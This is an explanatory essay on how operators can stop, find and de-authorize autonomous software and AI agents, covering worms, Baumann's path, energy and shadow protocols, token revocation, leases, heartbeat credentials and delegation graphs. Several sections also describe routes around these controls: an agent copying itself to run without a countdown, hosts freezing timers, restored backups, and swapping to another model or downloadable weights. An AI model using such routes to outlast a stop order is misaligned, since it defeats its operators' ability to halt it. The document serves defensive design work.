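Sending a stop order to every machine sometimes lets an operator stop a program without locating it. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes an early case at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, where more than 100 computers shared a local network. The worm was a program that ran on several of these machines at once, and its parts, called segments, sent each other status reports. If a segment stopped reporting, the others found an idle machine and copied the program onto it.

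Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running one night, and by morning dozens of machines had crashed. They suspect that a copy of the program had become corrupted. Every machine that loaded it crashed, so the worm was always short of a segment and kept looking for another machine. When someone restarted a computer, the worm took it over and crashed it again. Nobody knew which machines were still running segments, and some of those that might have been were in locked rooms.

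The researchers had built in an emergency stop for such a case. They sent a packet over the network that every worm was programmed to treat as a stop command, and all the worms stopped, leaving about 100 crashed machines. This worked because the packet could reach every segment and the corruption had evidently spared the code that responded to it. The manufacturer can't count on either condition once its agent is on the supplier's server, because the supplier can block the packet or remove the code.

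Shoch and Hupp also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shut down a worm that grew too large. Worms could grow even when nothing was corrupted. If someone disconnected the link between a worm's two segments, each segment treated the other as dead and started a replacement, so there were two worms when the link came back.

Programmers on the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, had tried hunting programs down instead. Their Creeper program moved from computer to computer, and a later version sometimes copied itself as well. Another program, Reaper, moved through the network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out. A program like Reaper has to find copies faster than they multiply, and it needs access to every machine that might be running one.

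### Following a trail or asking a register

With Baumann's path concept, the operator can find an agent without searching every machine. When an agent leaves a host, the host keeps a pointer containing the agent's identifier and destination. In the running example, the laptop points to the rented server, which points to the supplier's server. The manufacturer sends a request for the agent's location to the laptop, and the request is forwarded along the pointers until the supplier's server replies. The laptop can then point directly to the supplier's server, and the rented server can delete its pointer. If an agent returns to a host it has already visited, the software removes the loop from the path.

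The pointers cost no extra messages while the agent travels, and the agent never has to report home. But the trail can become as long as the number of hosts in the system, and the search fails if a single host along it is unreachable. If each host is reachable 99% of the time, independently of the others, a search that depends on 20 hosts succeeds only

$$0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$$

of the time.

A central register avoids long trails. The Object Management Group's *Mobile Agent Facility Specification* (2000), an industry standard to which IBM and General Magic contributed, includes a register called MAFFinder for the names and locations of agents. The specification does not prescribe how to keep the register current. Every agent could record each move, but this slows travel and can overload the register. The register could instead list only agents that choose to advertise themselves, but an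 operator would then have to find the others by following a trail or searching every host.

An operator who knows where the agent is can use the standard's three control calls. `suspend_agent` stops an agent but keeps its state, `resume_agent` starts it again, and `terminate_agent` ends it permanently. The specification mentions a suspected security violation as one reason to suspend an agent. Another call lists all the agents on a host that represent a particular person or organization, so the manufacturer could find its sub-agent on the rented server even if everyone had forgotten about it.

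An agent may move after the operator looks up its location but before the stop order arrives. The old host then returns the error "agent not found", which does not prove that the agent has ended. Sending the stop order itself along the trail of pointers makes this error less likely, because the order can follow an agent that has just left.

The standard also limits authentication to agents that travel directly from a host belonging to their own operator. It leaves out agents that move on from someone else's host because the security technology of the time could not handle them. The manufacturer's purchasing agent reaches the supplier from a rented server that belongs to a third company, so under this standard the supplier could not verify whom the agent represents. It would therefore have no sure way to tell whose stop order to obey.

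### Deciding which agents are orphans

For passive termination, hosts need a rule for identifying orphans. Ordinary distributed systems base this rule on how their programs are related. A server can drop a request when the client that sent it is gone, and an operating system can end a process whose parent has ended. A garbage collector, which frees unused memory, removes objects that no active part of the program can reach.

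Baumann explains why mobile agents may lack such relationships. Suppose the purchasing agent creates a sub-agent to collect quotes overnight, tells it to deliver them to a reporting agent that will start in the morning, and then ends. The sub-agent's parent is gone, and the agent that needs its results does not exist yet. The sub-agent looks like an orphan under the ordinary rules, although someone still needs its work.

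The designer therefore has to create an artificial relationship and define orphans in terms of it. According to Baumann, no single definition suits every application. Baumann and Rothermel add in *The Shadow Approach* (1998) that existing algorithms for distributed systems mostly assume that machines do not crash and networks do not split. The algorithms also assume that processes cooperate, but a malicious agent may try to escape control. In the doctoral thesis *Control algorithms for mobile agents* (1999), Baumann nevertheless found that adapted garbage-collection algorithms rest on the same principles as the methods designed for agents.

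### A budget that runs out

In Baumann's energy concept, an orphan is an agent that has used up its energy. Each agent starts with a certain amount. The host deducts energy for every service the agent uses and, at regular intervals, for staying alive. Sleeping agents use energy at a lower rate. When an agent's energy falls below a threshold, the host notifies the agent, which can send a request home for more and sleep until it gets an answer. The operator's application decides whether to send more. If the agent's energy reaches zero, the host removes it.

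An agent that creates a child agent has to give the child some of its own energy. Otherwise, the parent could create a sleeping child with a full balance just before its own ran out, and the child could later do the same. The system also has to limit each agent's balance, because an agent that could store unlimited energy would never have to ask for more.

Suppose a host charges 1 unit per minute for an active agent, 0.1 units per minute for a sleeping one and 10 units for each query to the stock system. The purchasing agent has 300 units left when the manufacturer decides to send no more. If the agent makes one query a minute, it uses 11 units a minute and ends after about 27 minutes. If it sleeps instead, it lasts 50 hours. The manufacturer can be sure that the agent will end but not when, and the protocol gives the manufacturer no way to reach the agent sooner.

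The method's main advantage is that a host can check the balance without contacting anyone. Energy is also less tempting to steal than money, because a host can't spend it elsewhere. But the agent depends on its operator's application to answer in time. Baumann mentions an application that runs only every other week to collect its agents' results. It would have to run more often just to send energy, or give its agents so much energy that the limit would hardly matter.

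Telescript's permits worked similarly, capping an agent's lifetime and computation. White explains that an agent could also set itself a temporary limit below its real one. If it exceeded the temporary limit, it only received a notice, which gave it a chance to finish in an orderly way. A permit could also deny an agent the right to create other agents, so the operator would have no descendants to track down.

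### The shadow protocol

Baumann's third design combines a limited lifetime for agents with a trail of pointers. The operator's application creates a shadow, a small record on a machine that is always online. Every agent the application creates depends on that shadow, so the application can be switched off while the agents work.

Each agent has a time to live, $T$, which its current host counts down. When it reaches zero, the host sends the shadow's machine a message with the agent's identifier and location. If the shadow still exists, its machine records the location and sends back a new time to live. The agent cannot move while it waits for this reply. If no reply arrives within a contact timeout, $\delta$, the host removes the agent. An agent could avoid removal by asking for a very long timeout, so the host uses the shorter of the agent's timeout and its own.

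To stop all its agents, the operator deletes the shadow. Suppose it does so at time $q$, and an agent last renewed its time to live at $r$, which must have been earlier. The host starts the next check at $r + T$ and waits at most $\delta$ for a reply, so the agent ends no later than

$$r + T + \delta \;\le\; q + T + \delta.$$

The worst case is an agent that renewed just before the operator deleted the shadow. It can run for another $T + \delta$.

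Suppose the manufacturer has put a shadow on a company server, with a time to live of 30 minutes and a timeout of five minutes. It discovers the wrong price limit at 10:20 and deletes the shadow immediately. If the hosts follow the protocol, no agent can run past 10:55. If the purchasing agent last renewed at 10:19, its countdown reaches zero at 10:49 and the supplier's server removes it at 10:54. The sub-agent on the rented server inherited the same shadow and countdown, so it ends at about the same time, even if nobody at the manufacturer remembers it.

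At 10:48, with one minute left, the purchasing agent starts another sub-agent, which also gets one minute, so its host starts a check at 10:49. If the sub-agent got a fresh 30 minutes instead, it could run until 11:18 and start a sub-agent of its own at 11:17, which could run until 11:47. Each agent would end at its check, but there would always be a newer one still waiting for its check. A sub-agent inherits only its parent's remaining time, so the limit of 10:55 applies to every descendant.

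If the manufacturer does not want to wait that long, it can start from the location in the agent's last check and follow the pointers that hosts in the shadow protocol keep to agents that have left. A pointer expires once the agent must either have checked in from a new location or ended, so the pointers cover only the moves since the last check.

Agents that share a host and a shadow can share their checks, which saves messages. One agent's renewal then extends the lives of the others, and the pointers to a particular agent may expire while it is still running. The operator may then be unable to find and end that agent individually, but can still end the whole group, because a stop order sent along all the remaining pointers reaches every member.

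### Broken links and lost contact

A missing pointer makes an agent impossible to find under the path concept, but only delays the search under the shadow protocol, because the agent's host contacts the shadow within $T$ and reports the new location.

Losing contact with the shadow's machine is more serious because it can end agents that nobody wanted to stop. A host cannot tell whether that machine has crashed or a network connection has failed. It tries several times, then assumes that the shadow no longer exists and removes the agent. If the agents' countdowns are evenly spread, an outage of length $L$ ends roughly

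$$\frac{L - \delta}{T}$$

of them, for $L$ between $\delta$ and $T + \delta$. With the manufacturer's settings, an outage of five minutes does no harm, one of 20 minutes ends half the agents, and one of 35 minutes ends them all. A longer timeout would protect agents against outages, but every added minute also delays a deliberate stop by up to a minute.

Baumann and Rothermel acknowledge that the protocol handles lasting faults poorly and suggest keeping several copies of the shadow. Baumann had also proposed giving an agent an energy allowance to use while its shadow is unreachable. The agent could keep working in case the connection returned, or sleep to make the energy last longer.

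The shadow can also move closer to its agents, leaving a pointer on each machine it moves from. If this trail breaks, agents can no longer renew their time to live. Baumann and Rothermel suggest that the last reachable machine on the trail should renew it on the shadow's behalf. This keeps the agents running through longer failures but raises the worst-case time to $2T$, which is an hour in the manufacturer's case.

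### What the protocols cost

The Stuttgart researchers implemented all three protocols in Mole, their mobile-agent system. The table compares the protocols, using Baumann's qualitative ratings rather than measurements for the number of messages.

| | Energy | Path | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of termination | Passive | Active | Both |
| Longest wait for a passive stop | No fixed limit | Not available | $T + \delta$ |
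| Messages while agents work | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Messages to end an agent | Low | High | Medium |
| What must be reachable to keep an agent alive | The operator's application | Nothing | The shadow's machine |
| Effect of a missing pointer | None, as there are no pointers | The agent cannot be found | Active termination may have to wait for the next check |

With a time to live of 30 minutes, each agent needs 48 checks a day, or 96 messages including the replies. An agent that wakes only once every two weeks would cause 1,344 messages between tasks, and Baumann concedes that the energy concept needs far fewer messages for such agents. This traffic matters less today, since even a time to live of one minute takes only 2,880 short messages a day per agent. With a timeout of one minute, that setting would cut the longest wait to two minutes, but the agent could hardly work offline.

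### Hosts and copies that escape the countdown

Baumann rated all three protocols as free of loopholes, but considered only loopholes that an agent might exploit. Baumann and Rothermel consider failures in which machines stop working or networks split, but not a host that keeps running and breaks the rules.

Both protocols that limit an agent's life rely on the host to do the counting. A supplier that profits from the wrong price limit could stop the countdown or add energy to the agent's balance. The operator might not notice, because the shadow's machine treats an agent as ended and deletes its entry if no check arrives within $T + \delta$. An agent whose countdown has been stopped also sends no checks, so the manufacturer's records would show it as gone while it was still placing orders.

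Sealing the agent in an enclave would help. An energy budget then has an advantage over a time limit, because the enclave's code can count the agent's actions without relying on the host's clock. The host could restore spent energy only by restarting the enclave from an older saved state, which hardware counters can detect.

A backup can also extend an agent's life. The countdown stores the minutes remaining rather than an expiry time, so a backup with 20 minutes left still has 20 minutes when someone starts it a month later. On an honest host, it runs for those 20 minutes and then checks with the shadow. If the operator has deleted the shadow, the host removes the copy, even if the operator never knew about that copy.

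But if the shadow still exists, it will renew both the copy and the original. In the published code, the shadow looks up agents by identifier and overwrites the old location with the new one, so two copies would appear as a single agent that keeps moving between hosts. If each check also included the epoch, the shadow could refuse to renew the older copy.

The rule for children has a similar limit. It works because an agent in Mole can create another only through the system, which assigns the shadow and the remaining time. An OpenClaw agent with command-line access could copy its own directory and start the copy as an ordinary program. Unless the host prevented this, the copy would have no shadow and no countdown.

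Moving an OpenClaw agent by hand also leaves no forwarding pointer, so the operator has to note the new location. Active termination is easier in Wactorz, because a central machine arranges each move and can contact the new host. On a system that restarts crashed agents, the supervisor would also have to treat an expired countdown as a deliberate end, or it would restart the agent.

An operator could add a simple version of the shadow protocol to a present-day harness. The harness would report its location and epoch every few minutes and shut down if it got no renewal. On a host the operator does not trust, the services the agent uses would also have to enforce the deadline, for instance by accepting only credentials that expire when the agent's time to live runs out.

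## Stopping an agent by withdrawing its credentials and model access

The manufacturer can stop its purchasing agent from buying valves without reaching the agent. An order takes effect only if the purchasing platform accepts it, which requires a valid token. If the platform refuses the token, the agent can keep running on the supplier's server with its wrong price limit, but it can't spend anything. Withdrawing a credential so that services stop accepting it is called revocation. It also works against copies that nobody knows about and on hosts that ignore stop orders. In the shadow protocol, the host counts down the agent's remaining time, but the service determines when a token expires, and the supplier doesn't control the service.

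Revocation does not stop actions that need no credential, such as probing the supplier's network. It also does not erase what the agent has learned. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) points out that an agent that has read 50 records still has their contents after it loses access to the database.

### How a service learns that a token is no longer good

Many services use OAuth 2.0, a standard under which an agent presents an access token with each request and uses a longer-lived refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires. The purchasing agent's access token lasts an hour, so the agent needs a refresh token or something similar to work overnight.

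*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs for access tokens. Some tokens are reference numbers that the service has to look up with the issuer at every request, so the issuer can revoke them at once. Others are self-contained. They list the agent's permissions and an expiry time, and the issuer signs them. The service checks the signature and expiry time without contacting anyone. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (Insinuator, 2026) explains that in Microsoft's login system, a service that validates a token this way does not check whether anything has changed since the system issued it.

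Under the standard, issuers must support revoking refresh tokens, but support for revoking access tokens is only recommended. If the manufacturer revokes the refresh token at 10:20, the agent may still be able to place orders with its access token until 11:00. The issuer also returns the same success code for an invalid token as for one it has revoked, so a manufacturer that submits an outdated token by mistake will still get a success message.

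An issuer can shorten the delay by publishing a list of revoked tokens, which services download at intervals, or by requiring services to check every token online. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers the extra waiting time for online checks acceptable in most cases, and suggests tokens that expire after about five minutes as an alternative. An agent then has to keep requesting new tokens, and the issuer stops it by refusing to issue them.

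The issuer can also notify services when it revokes a credential. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes a system that aims to do this in near real time, although notices can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Because services no longer rely on expiry alone, Microsoft lets tokens in this system last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). The longer lifetime makes applications more stable, but an agent could keep its access for more than a day if the notice never arrives.

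*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments, replaces an agent's credentials at every restart. The old credentials stop working, so a copy restored from an earlier checkpoint has no valid keys.

### Leases

A lease gives its holder a right for a limited time. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A computer with a 10-second lease on a file could use its copy for 10 seconds without checking whether the file had changed. Before changing the file, the server needed every leaseholder's approval. If a leaseholder had crashed or lost its connection, the server waited until its lease ran out.

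The same reasoning applies to an agent that its operator cannot reach. Once the lease has expired, the operator knows that services will refuse the agent, even if no message confirms it. The operator can then give the agent's tasks to a successor without the risk that both will act.

Gray and Cheriton found that short leases add little traffic. A 10-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies up to date by 90% compared with checking at every read. Total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired.

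Leases depend on clocks. In Gray and Cheriton's system, a slow clock on the holder's computer was dangerous because the holder could keep using a lease that the server considered expired. A token avoids this problem because the service decides when the token has expired. The supplier gains nothing by changing the clock on its own server, but a slow clock at the purchasing platform would give the agent extra time.

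Suppose the platform has a login server that issues tokens and an order server that accepts orders. The manufacturer withdraws the agent's access at 10:20. The table shows how long the agent can still place new orders under different arrangements.

| Method | Latest new order | If the two servers lose contact |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token, issued at 10:00 for one hour | 11:00 | No change |
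| Revocation list, downloaded every 15 minutes | 10:35 | The token works until it expires, unless the order server refuses to rely on an old list |
| Online check of every order | Seconds after 10:20 | The order server must refuse everyone or risk accepting revoked tokens |
| Notice to the order server, with a delay of up to 15 minutes | 10:35 | The token works until it expires |
| Self-contained token renewed every five minutes | 10:25 | No change |
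| Ten-second lease | Ten seconds after 10:20 | No change |

### Limiting uses instead of minutes

A time limit on a credential lets a fast agent do more damage than a slow one. If an agent performs $v$ operations per second and its token remains valid for $T$ seconds after revocation, it can perform up to $vT$ unauthorized operations. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity-management company Okta, proposes limiting the number of operations instead. A credential valid for $n$ uses allows at most $n$ more operations after revocation, however fast the agent works. To continue, the agent has to request a new credential, which the issuer refuses.

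In one of Parakhin's simulations, an agent performed 100 operations per time step. It performed 6,000 unauthorized operations under a 60-step lease, 500 when a revocation notice took five steps to arrive, and 50 with a credential limited to 50 uses. These numbers follow from the formulas, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about real systems.

Parakhin acknowledges that an agent could choose the $n$ operations that do the most damage. Fifty orders for valves could be ruinous, so a limit in euros would suit the purchasing agent better. The service must count the uses itself, because a host could restore an earlier copy of a counter that the agent carries. If two services accept the same credential, they need a shared counter, or each will allow the full number of uses. The credential should also have an expiry date, so that somebody who starts an old backup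 next month can't use the remaining operations.

### Heartbeat credentials

When an operator stops a parent agent, its sub-agents may still have valid tokens. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (2026), Deochake, of the computer security company SentinelOne, calls these sub-agents zombies and proposes a credential that works only while the parent keeps signalling that it is running.

The parent has a private identity key. From it, the parent derives a secret for creating its children's keys and a separate key pair for signing heartbeats, with private half $a_p$ and public half $A_p$. For a child with identifier $\mathrm{id}_c$, it computes

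$$k_c = \mathrm{Derive}(\text{secret}, \mathrm{id}_c), \qquad b_c = H(A_p, \mathrm{id}_c).$$

The child uses $k_c$ as its own private key. The hash $b_c$ goes into the child's credential and ties it to this parent's heartbeats.

Time is divided into slots of length $\Delta$. In each slot, numbered $j$, the parent signs one heartbeat and sends it to all its children:

$$\sigma_j = \mathrm{Sign}_{a_p}\big(H(A_p, j)\big).$$

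When a child wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number $c$. The child replies with its credential, the latest heartbeat and the signature

$$\mathrm{Sign}_{k_c}(c, j, \sigma_j).$$

The service then checks that the heartbeat is recent enough, that the parent signed it, that $b_c$ matches the parent's public key and the child's identifier, and that the child signed the reply. The service needs only its clock and a stored copy of $A_p$, so the check works even if it has lost contact with the operator. Someone who steals a child's key can use it only while fresh heartbeats keep coming.

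If the service accepts heartbeats up to $W$ seconds old and clocks differ by at most $\varepsilon$, a child keeps its authority after the parent stops for at most

$$W + \Delta + \varepsilon.$$

Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and uses a freshness window of 30 seconds, which gives a worst case of 40 seconds plus the clock error. If the parent signs a heartbeat at 10:20:00 and stops immediately, the service accepts it during the heartbeat's 10-second slot and the next three, until 10:20:40. If the parent stops at 10:20:09 instead, the heartbeat still expires at 10:20:40, so the child has 31 seconds left.

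### What the heartbeat tests showed

Deochake measured a delay of 39.2 seconds with the recommended settings and describes this as a 90-fold improvement over one-hour tokens (3,600 seconds divided by 40). The improvement over five-minute tokens would be 7.5-fold.

Another test used five working agents based on GPT-4o-mini, configured for a 20-second limit. After Deochake ended their parent, the agents with one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds, and their tokens remained valid for almost another hour. With heartbeat credentials, the agents made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and none after that. Deochake also told an agent to ignore authentication errors and keep going. It tried, but the service refused all ten of its requests.

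The largest test of a hierarchy had 49 agents in four levels: one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After the root stopped, all the others lost access within 16 seconds, under the limit of 20. In a smaller test with three levels, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, longer than the eight seconds the formula allows. Deochake still counts this as a pass, and the excess may be only a delay in measurement.

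Hierarchies raise a larger problem because the published procedure checks only the heartbeat from the agent's immediate parent. If the root stops but a coordinator keeps running, the coordinator can keep signing heartbeats for its workers. The service therefore has to check a heartbeat from every level above the agent. Deochake evidently intends this, since the paper says that the number of signatures to check grows with the depth of the hierarchy.

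Lost messages can also stop agents that the operator meant to keep running. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests, because an agent had to miss several heartbeats in a row before it was refused. A complete loss of contact would halt every agent after 40 seconds. The guaranteed time limit is counted from when the operator stops the parent, so it does not include the time needed to notice a problem.

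### When the parent agent moves with its key

The purchasing agent is the parent of the sub-agent on the rented server. Deochake assumes that the parent's heartbeat key is in an enclave and that nobody can extract it. If the purchasing agent moves unsealed to the supplier's server and takes the key along, the supplier can copy it.

The manufacturer then ends the agent at 10:20 and expects the sub-agent to lose access by 10:20:40. But the supplier keeps signing heartbeats with the copied key, and every service that has stored the matching public key accepts them, so the 40-second limit no longer applies. To stop the sub-agent, the manufacturer has to tell each service to reject that public key, which requires the network connection that heartbeats were supposed to make unnecessary. Deochake says that the offline guarantee doesn't cover a stolen parent key.

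The identity key needs the same protection, because anyone who has it can derive the heartbeat key. Creating new keys after the move would not help on an unsealed host, since the supplier could copy those too.

A better solution is to give the purchasing agent a parent that never moves. The manufacturer could keep the top heartbeat key on its own server, and services would require a fresh heartbeat from that server as well as from the purchasing agent. The supplier could still forge the lower heartbeats and create sub-agents, but every agent in the family would lose access when the manufacturer's server stopped signing. The drawback is that none of them could work for longer than 40 seconds without a connection to the manufacturer.

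### Why offline work delays a stop

This cost is unavoidable. Let $D$ be the longest time that a service will accept an agent's requests without any new sign of approval from the operator. Suppose the last sign of approval dates from time $r$, and the operator decides at time $q$ to stop the agent, but no message gets through. The agent keeps its authority for another

$$S = r + D - q.$$

The operator may make its decision immediately after the last contact, in which case $q$ is almost equal to $r$ and $S$ is almost equal to $D$. An agent that may work for time $D$ without contact is therefore not guaranteed to stop in less than $D$.

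No protocol can avoid this. Until $r + D$, the service receives the same messages whether the operator wants to stop the agent or has merely lost its connection, so it cannot refuse the agent in one case and accept it in the other.

Renewing tokens more often does not help either if each new token lasts just as long. Suppose the agent gets a new 12-hour token every 10 minutes. If the connection fails, its current token will be less than 10 minutes old, so an operator who cannot get a message through must wait at least 11 hours and 50 minutes for it to expire.

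Suppose the purchasing agent works from 18:00 to 06:00, places up to four orders an hour and spends up to €2,000 on each. Its connection to the company fails at 18:00, and a minute later somebody discovers that its price limit is wrong. If the agent may work all night without contact, it can still place about 48 orders, worth up to €96,000. If $D$ is 30 minutes, it can place about two, worth up to €4,000, but any outage longer than 30 minutes will interrupt its work. With 40-second heartbeats, it has time for one order at most, but restarting a router could end purchasing for the night.

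The manufacturer can limit its losses without shortening $D$. If the agent spends at a rate $w$ and the platform enforces a total budget $B$, the most it can spend after the decision to stop is

$$\min(wD, B).$$

A budget of €5,000 a night limits the manufacturer's loss to €5,000, even at €8,000 an hour and with a $D$ of 12 hours. The manufacturer can also set a shorter $D$ for placing orders than for collecting quotes.

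Zhu and Wang use a ledger to keep copies of an agent from multiplying its budget. They in effect set $D$ to zero for every action the ledger protects, because their software refuses the action if it cannot check the agent's current authority. They chose this rule partly because an offline agent may hold a stored permission that depends on an ancestor the operator has since revoked, and a service that trusted that permission would let the agent act.

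Deochake's protocol lets a parent sign heartbeats in advance for a planned disconnection. Its children can use each one when its time slot arrives, so a child with 12 hours of these heartbeats can keep working for 12 hours after its parent stops. Deochake advises operators to limit the supply to a small multiple of the freshness window.

### Withdrawing one grant and keeping another

So far, stopping a parent has meant stopping all its children, but a sub-agent may work for more than one agent. Suppose the manufacturer's maintenance agent also uses the sub-agent on the rented server to collect prices for tools. If the manufacturer withdraws only the permission that came from the purchasing agent, the sub-agent should still be able to work for the maintenance agent.

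Heartbeat credentials handle this poorly. Each credential depends on one parent, so the sub-agent would need a separate credential from the maintenance agent. Deochake suggests that a parent can stop one child by no longer sending it heartbeats, but all the children receive the same heartbeat, so the excluded child could get a copy from another child.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose authority when an operator withdraws one delegation. They draw the delegations as a graph $G$, in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the first has given authority to the second. An agent may act if at least one unbroken chain of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as the manufacturer. If $\mathrm{reach}(G)$ is the set of agents with such a chain, the agents that should lose authority when the operator removes arrow $e$ are

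$$T(e) = \mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}).$$

This set contains the agents that had a chain before the removal and have none afterwards. When the manufacturer removes the arrow from the purchasing agent to the sub-agent, the set is empty because the sub-agent still has a chain through the maintenance agent.

Simpler rules revoke too much or too little. A rule that revokes everything below the withdrawn delegation would also stop the work the sub-agent does for maintenance. A rule limited to the manufacturer's own records can miss an agent at another company. For example, if the sub-agent has passed some of its authority to a third party's price-comparison agent, that agent may keep working after the sub-agent has lost its last delegation chain.

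When someone withdraws several delegations at once, the software has to remove all the corresponding arrows before it looks for surviving chains. Suppose the manufacturer withdraws both of the sub-agent's permissions, and the software works out the effect of each separately. Each calculation assumes that the other permission is still valid, so neither removes any agent's authority, and the sub-agent keeps working. When Liu and colleagues sampled nearly 40,000 groups of two to four withdrawals in random graphs, separate calculations missed at least one agent that should have lost authority in about 21% of cases.

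Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflows and inputs in the agent framework LangGraph and replayed 1,960 withdrawals. In 320 of these, a shared agent still had authority from another parent. Their rule preserved that authority every time, whereas the rule that revokes everything below a withdrawn delegation always removed it. Because they designed the workflows, the results do not show how often real agents share sub-agents.

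Services can check the result without a central register. The organization that grants a delegation signs it, and the organization that runs the receiving agent signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted. This prevents anyone from making an agent look unauthorized by leaving out a delegation that is still valid. But the method covers only cases in which one valid chain of delegations is enough to authorize the agent, and it does not notify services of a withdrawal. A service that has not received notice will keep accepting the agent, so the delays in the earlier table still apply.

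Preserving authority is also the wrong aim when the agent itself is faulty. If the sub-agent has copied the wrong price limit into its memory, it may use that limit in its work for maintenance too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, similarly notes that restricting an agent's permissions does not help if poisoned memory leads it to misuse a tool it is still allowed to use. The manufacturer should withdraw a single delegation when it no longer wants that work done, and revoke everything the agent holds when it no longer trusts the agent.

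### Cutting off the model

If the manufacturer deletes its key to the hosted model, or the provider refuses the key on its own initiative, neither the purchasing agent nor the sub-agent gets another reply from the model. Unlike revoking the order token, this stops new actions that need no credential, because the harness no longer receives instructions.

However, the provider can refuse only requests it recognizes. If the supplier replaces the manufacturer's key with one of its own, the agent's calls will look like any other customer's. The provider might still recognize the agent's instructions, but it would have to search for them, and the supplier could reword them. The supplier could also connect the harness to a different provider.

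Releasing a model's weights for download removes the provider's control altogether. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it planned to release the weights. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that this would let other organizations host and modify the model. Once a developer has released the weights, it cannot withdraw them from everyone who has a copy.

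An agent that switches to a downloadable model gives up little capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after a publicly available closed model the best downloadable models reached the same score on an index that combines several tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On a different index, Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

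Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. That hardly matters here, since an agent that loses access to a public model did not have access to the private ones. The size of the gap may not matter much either, because an agent that compares valve prices does not need the best model, and a model that could do the job six months ago can still do it.

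Hardware is a more serious obstacle, at least for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers in its weights, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Even at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Few valve suppliers own such a system. Anyone who rents one to them could stop the agent by ending the rental, but only if they knew what the machines were running. A smaller model needs much less hardware, so fewer outsiders would be able to intervene.

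An operator that wants to be able to stop its agent this way should therefore configure the harness to use one hosted model, with no substitute. If the operator does not trust the host, it would also have to seal the harness in an enclave so that the host could not change this setting. With only one model, the agent would stop whenever the provider had an outage, but it would avoid the changes in behavior that Kang and colleagues found between models.

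At 10:20, the manufacturer should revoke the refresh token first, so that the agent cannot obtain another access token, then revoke the access token and delete the model key. If the order server checks tokens locally, the access token will still work until 11:00, but the agent will have no model for deciding on orders. If the supplier provides another model, the agent can keep ordering until 11:00. After that, it can still compare prices for as long as the supplier provides the model, but the platform will refuse its orders. These steps do not cancel orders that the platform accepted before the token stopped working.

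## Confirming that nothing the agent started can still act

Suppose the purchasing agent, running on the supplier's server, reserves 20 valves at €90 each on the purchasing platform at 10:12. It then queues a message telling the sub-agent on the rented server to confirm the reservation at 10:45. The sub-agent's harness can confirm a reservation without calling a model. The platform requires only the reservation number, because it checked the agent's token when it accepted the reservation.

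At 10:20, the manufacturer cancels the agent's task, asks the supplier to end the process and revokes the token. All three steps succeed. The harness confirms the cancellation, the supplier truthfully reports that the process has ended, and the issuer returns a success code for the token. At 10:45, the sub-agent's harness reads the message and confirms the reservation, so the manufacturer buys 20 valves at more than twice the price it meant to pay.

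Zhu and Wang (2026) use a similar example in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* to show that these three confirmations are not enough to establish that an agent has been shut down. They use "carrier" to mean anything that can preserve or pass on an agent's authority, such as a queued message, a timer, a reservation, a sub-agent or a credential derived from an earlier one.

| What the manufacturer learns | What could still act |
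|---|---|
| The harness has cancelled the task | Work that the task had already handed to others |
| The agent's process has ended | Sub-agents, timers and messages on other machines |
| The issuer has revoked the token | Credentials derived from it, and requests that a service accepted earlier |
| One service has nothing outstanding | A message on its way there from another service |

Two common protocols, MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for connecting agents to each other, treat cancellation as a request. Zhu and Wang consider this reasonable, since remote work may already be impossible to stop. A confirmed cancellation is therefore only one piece of evidence that the work has stopped.

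### Actions that go ahead after a stop

The gap between a stop command and its effect can also open inside a single program. Developers often build harnesses with a framework, a software library that runs the agent's steps and provides controls such as approval requests and timeouts. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out what an operator would expect these controls to guarantee:

- While a run is paused for approval, none of its controlled actions take effect.
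- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- Once the operator sees that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect when the tool can no longer undo it, such as when it hands over an email for delivery. The vendors do not formally promise any of these guarantees. Khan infers them from the names of the controls and the documentation, and leaves it to the developers to say which failures are bugs.

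None of the six frameworks Khan tested met all four expectations. The tests used small fixed programs without a language model, so the failures came from the frameworks themselves. Five of them can ask a person for approval before an action: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all five, the request paused only the part of the run waiting for approval, while another action in the same step went ahead. That action finished before the framework could receive a decision, so no one could have rejected it in time. The sixth framework, CrewAI, asks for feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test.

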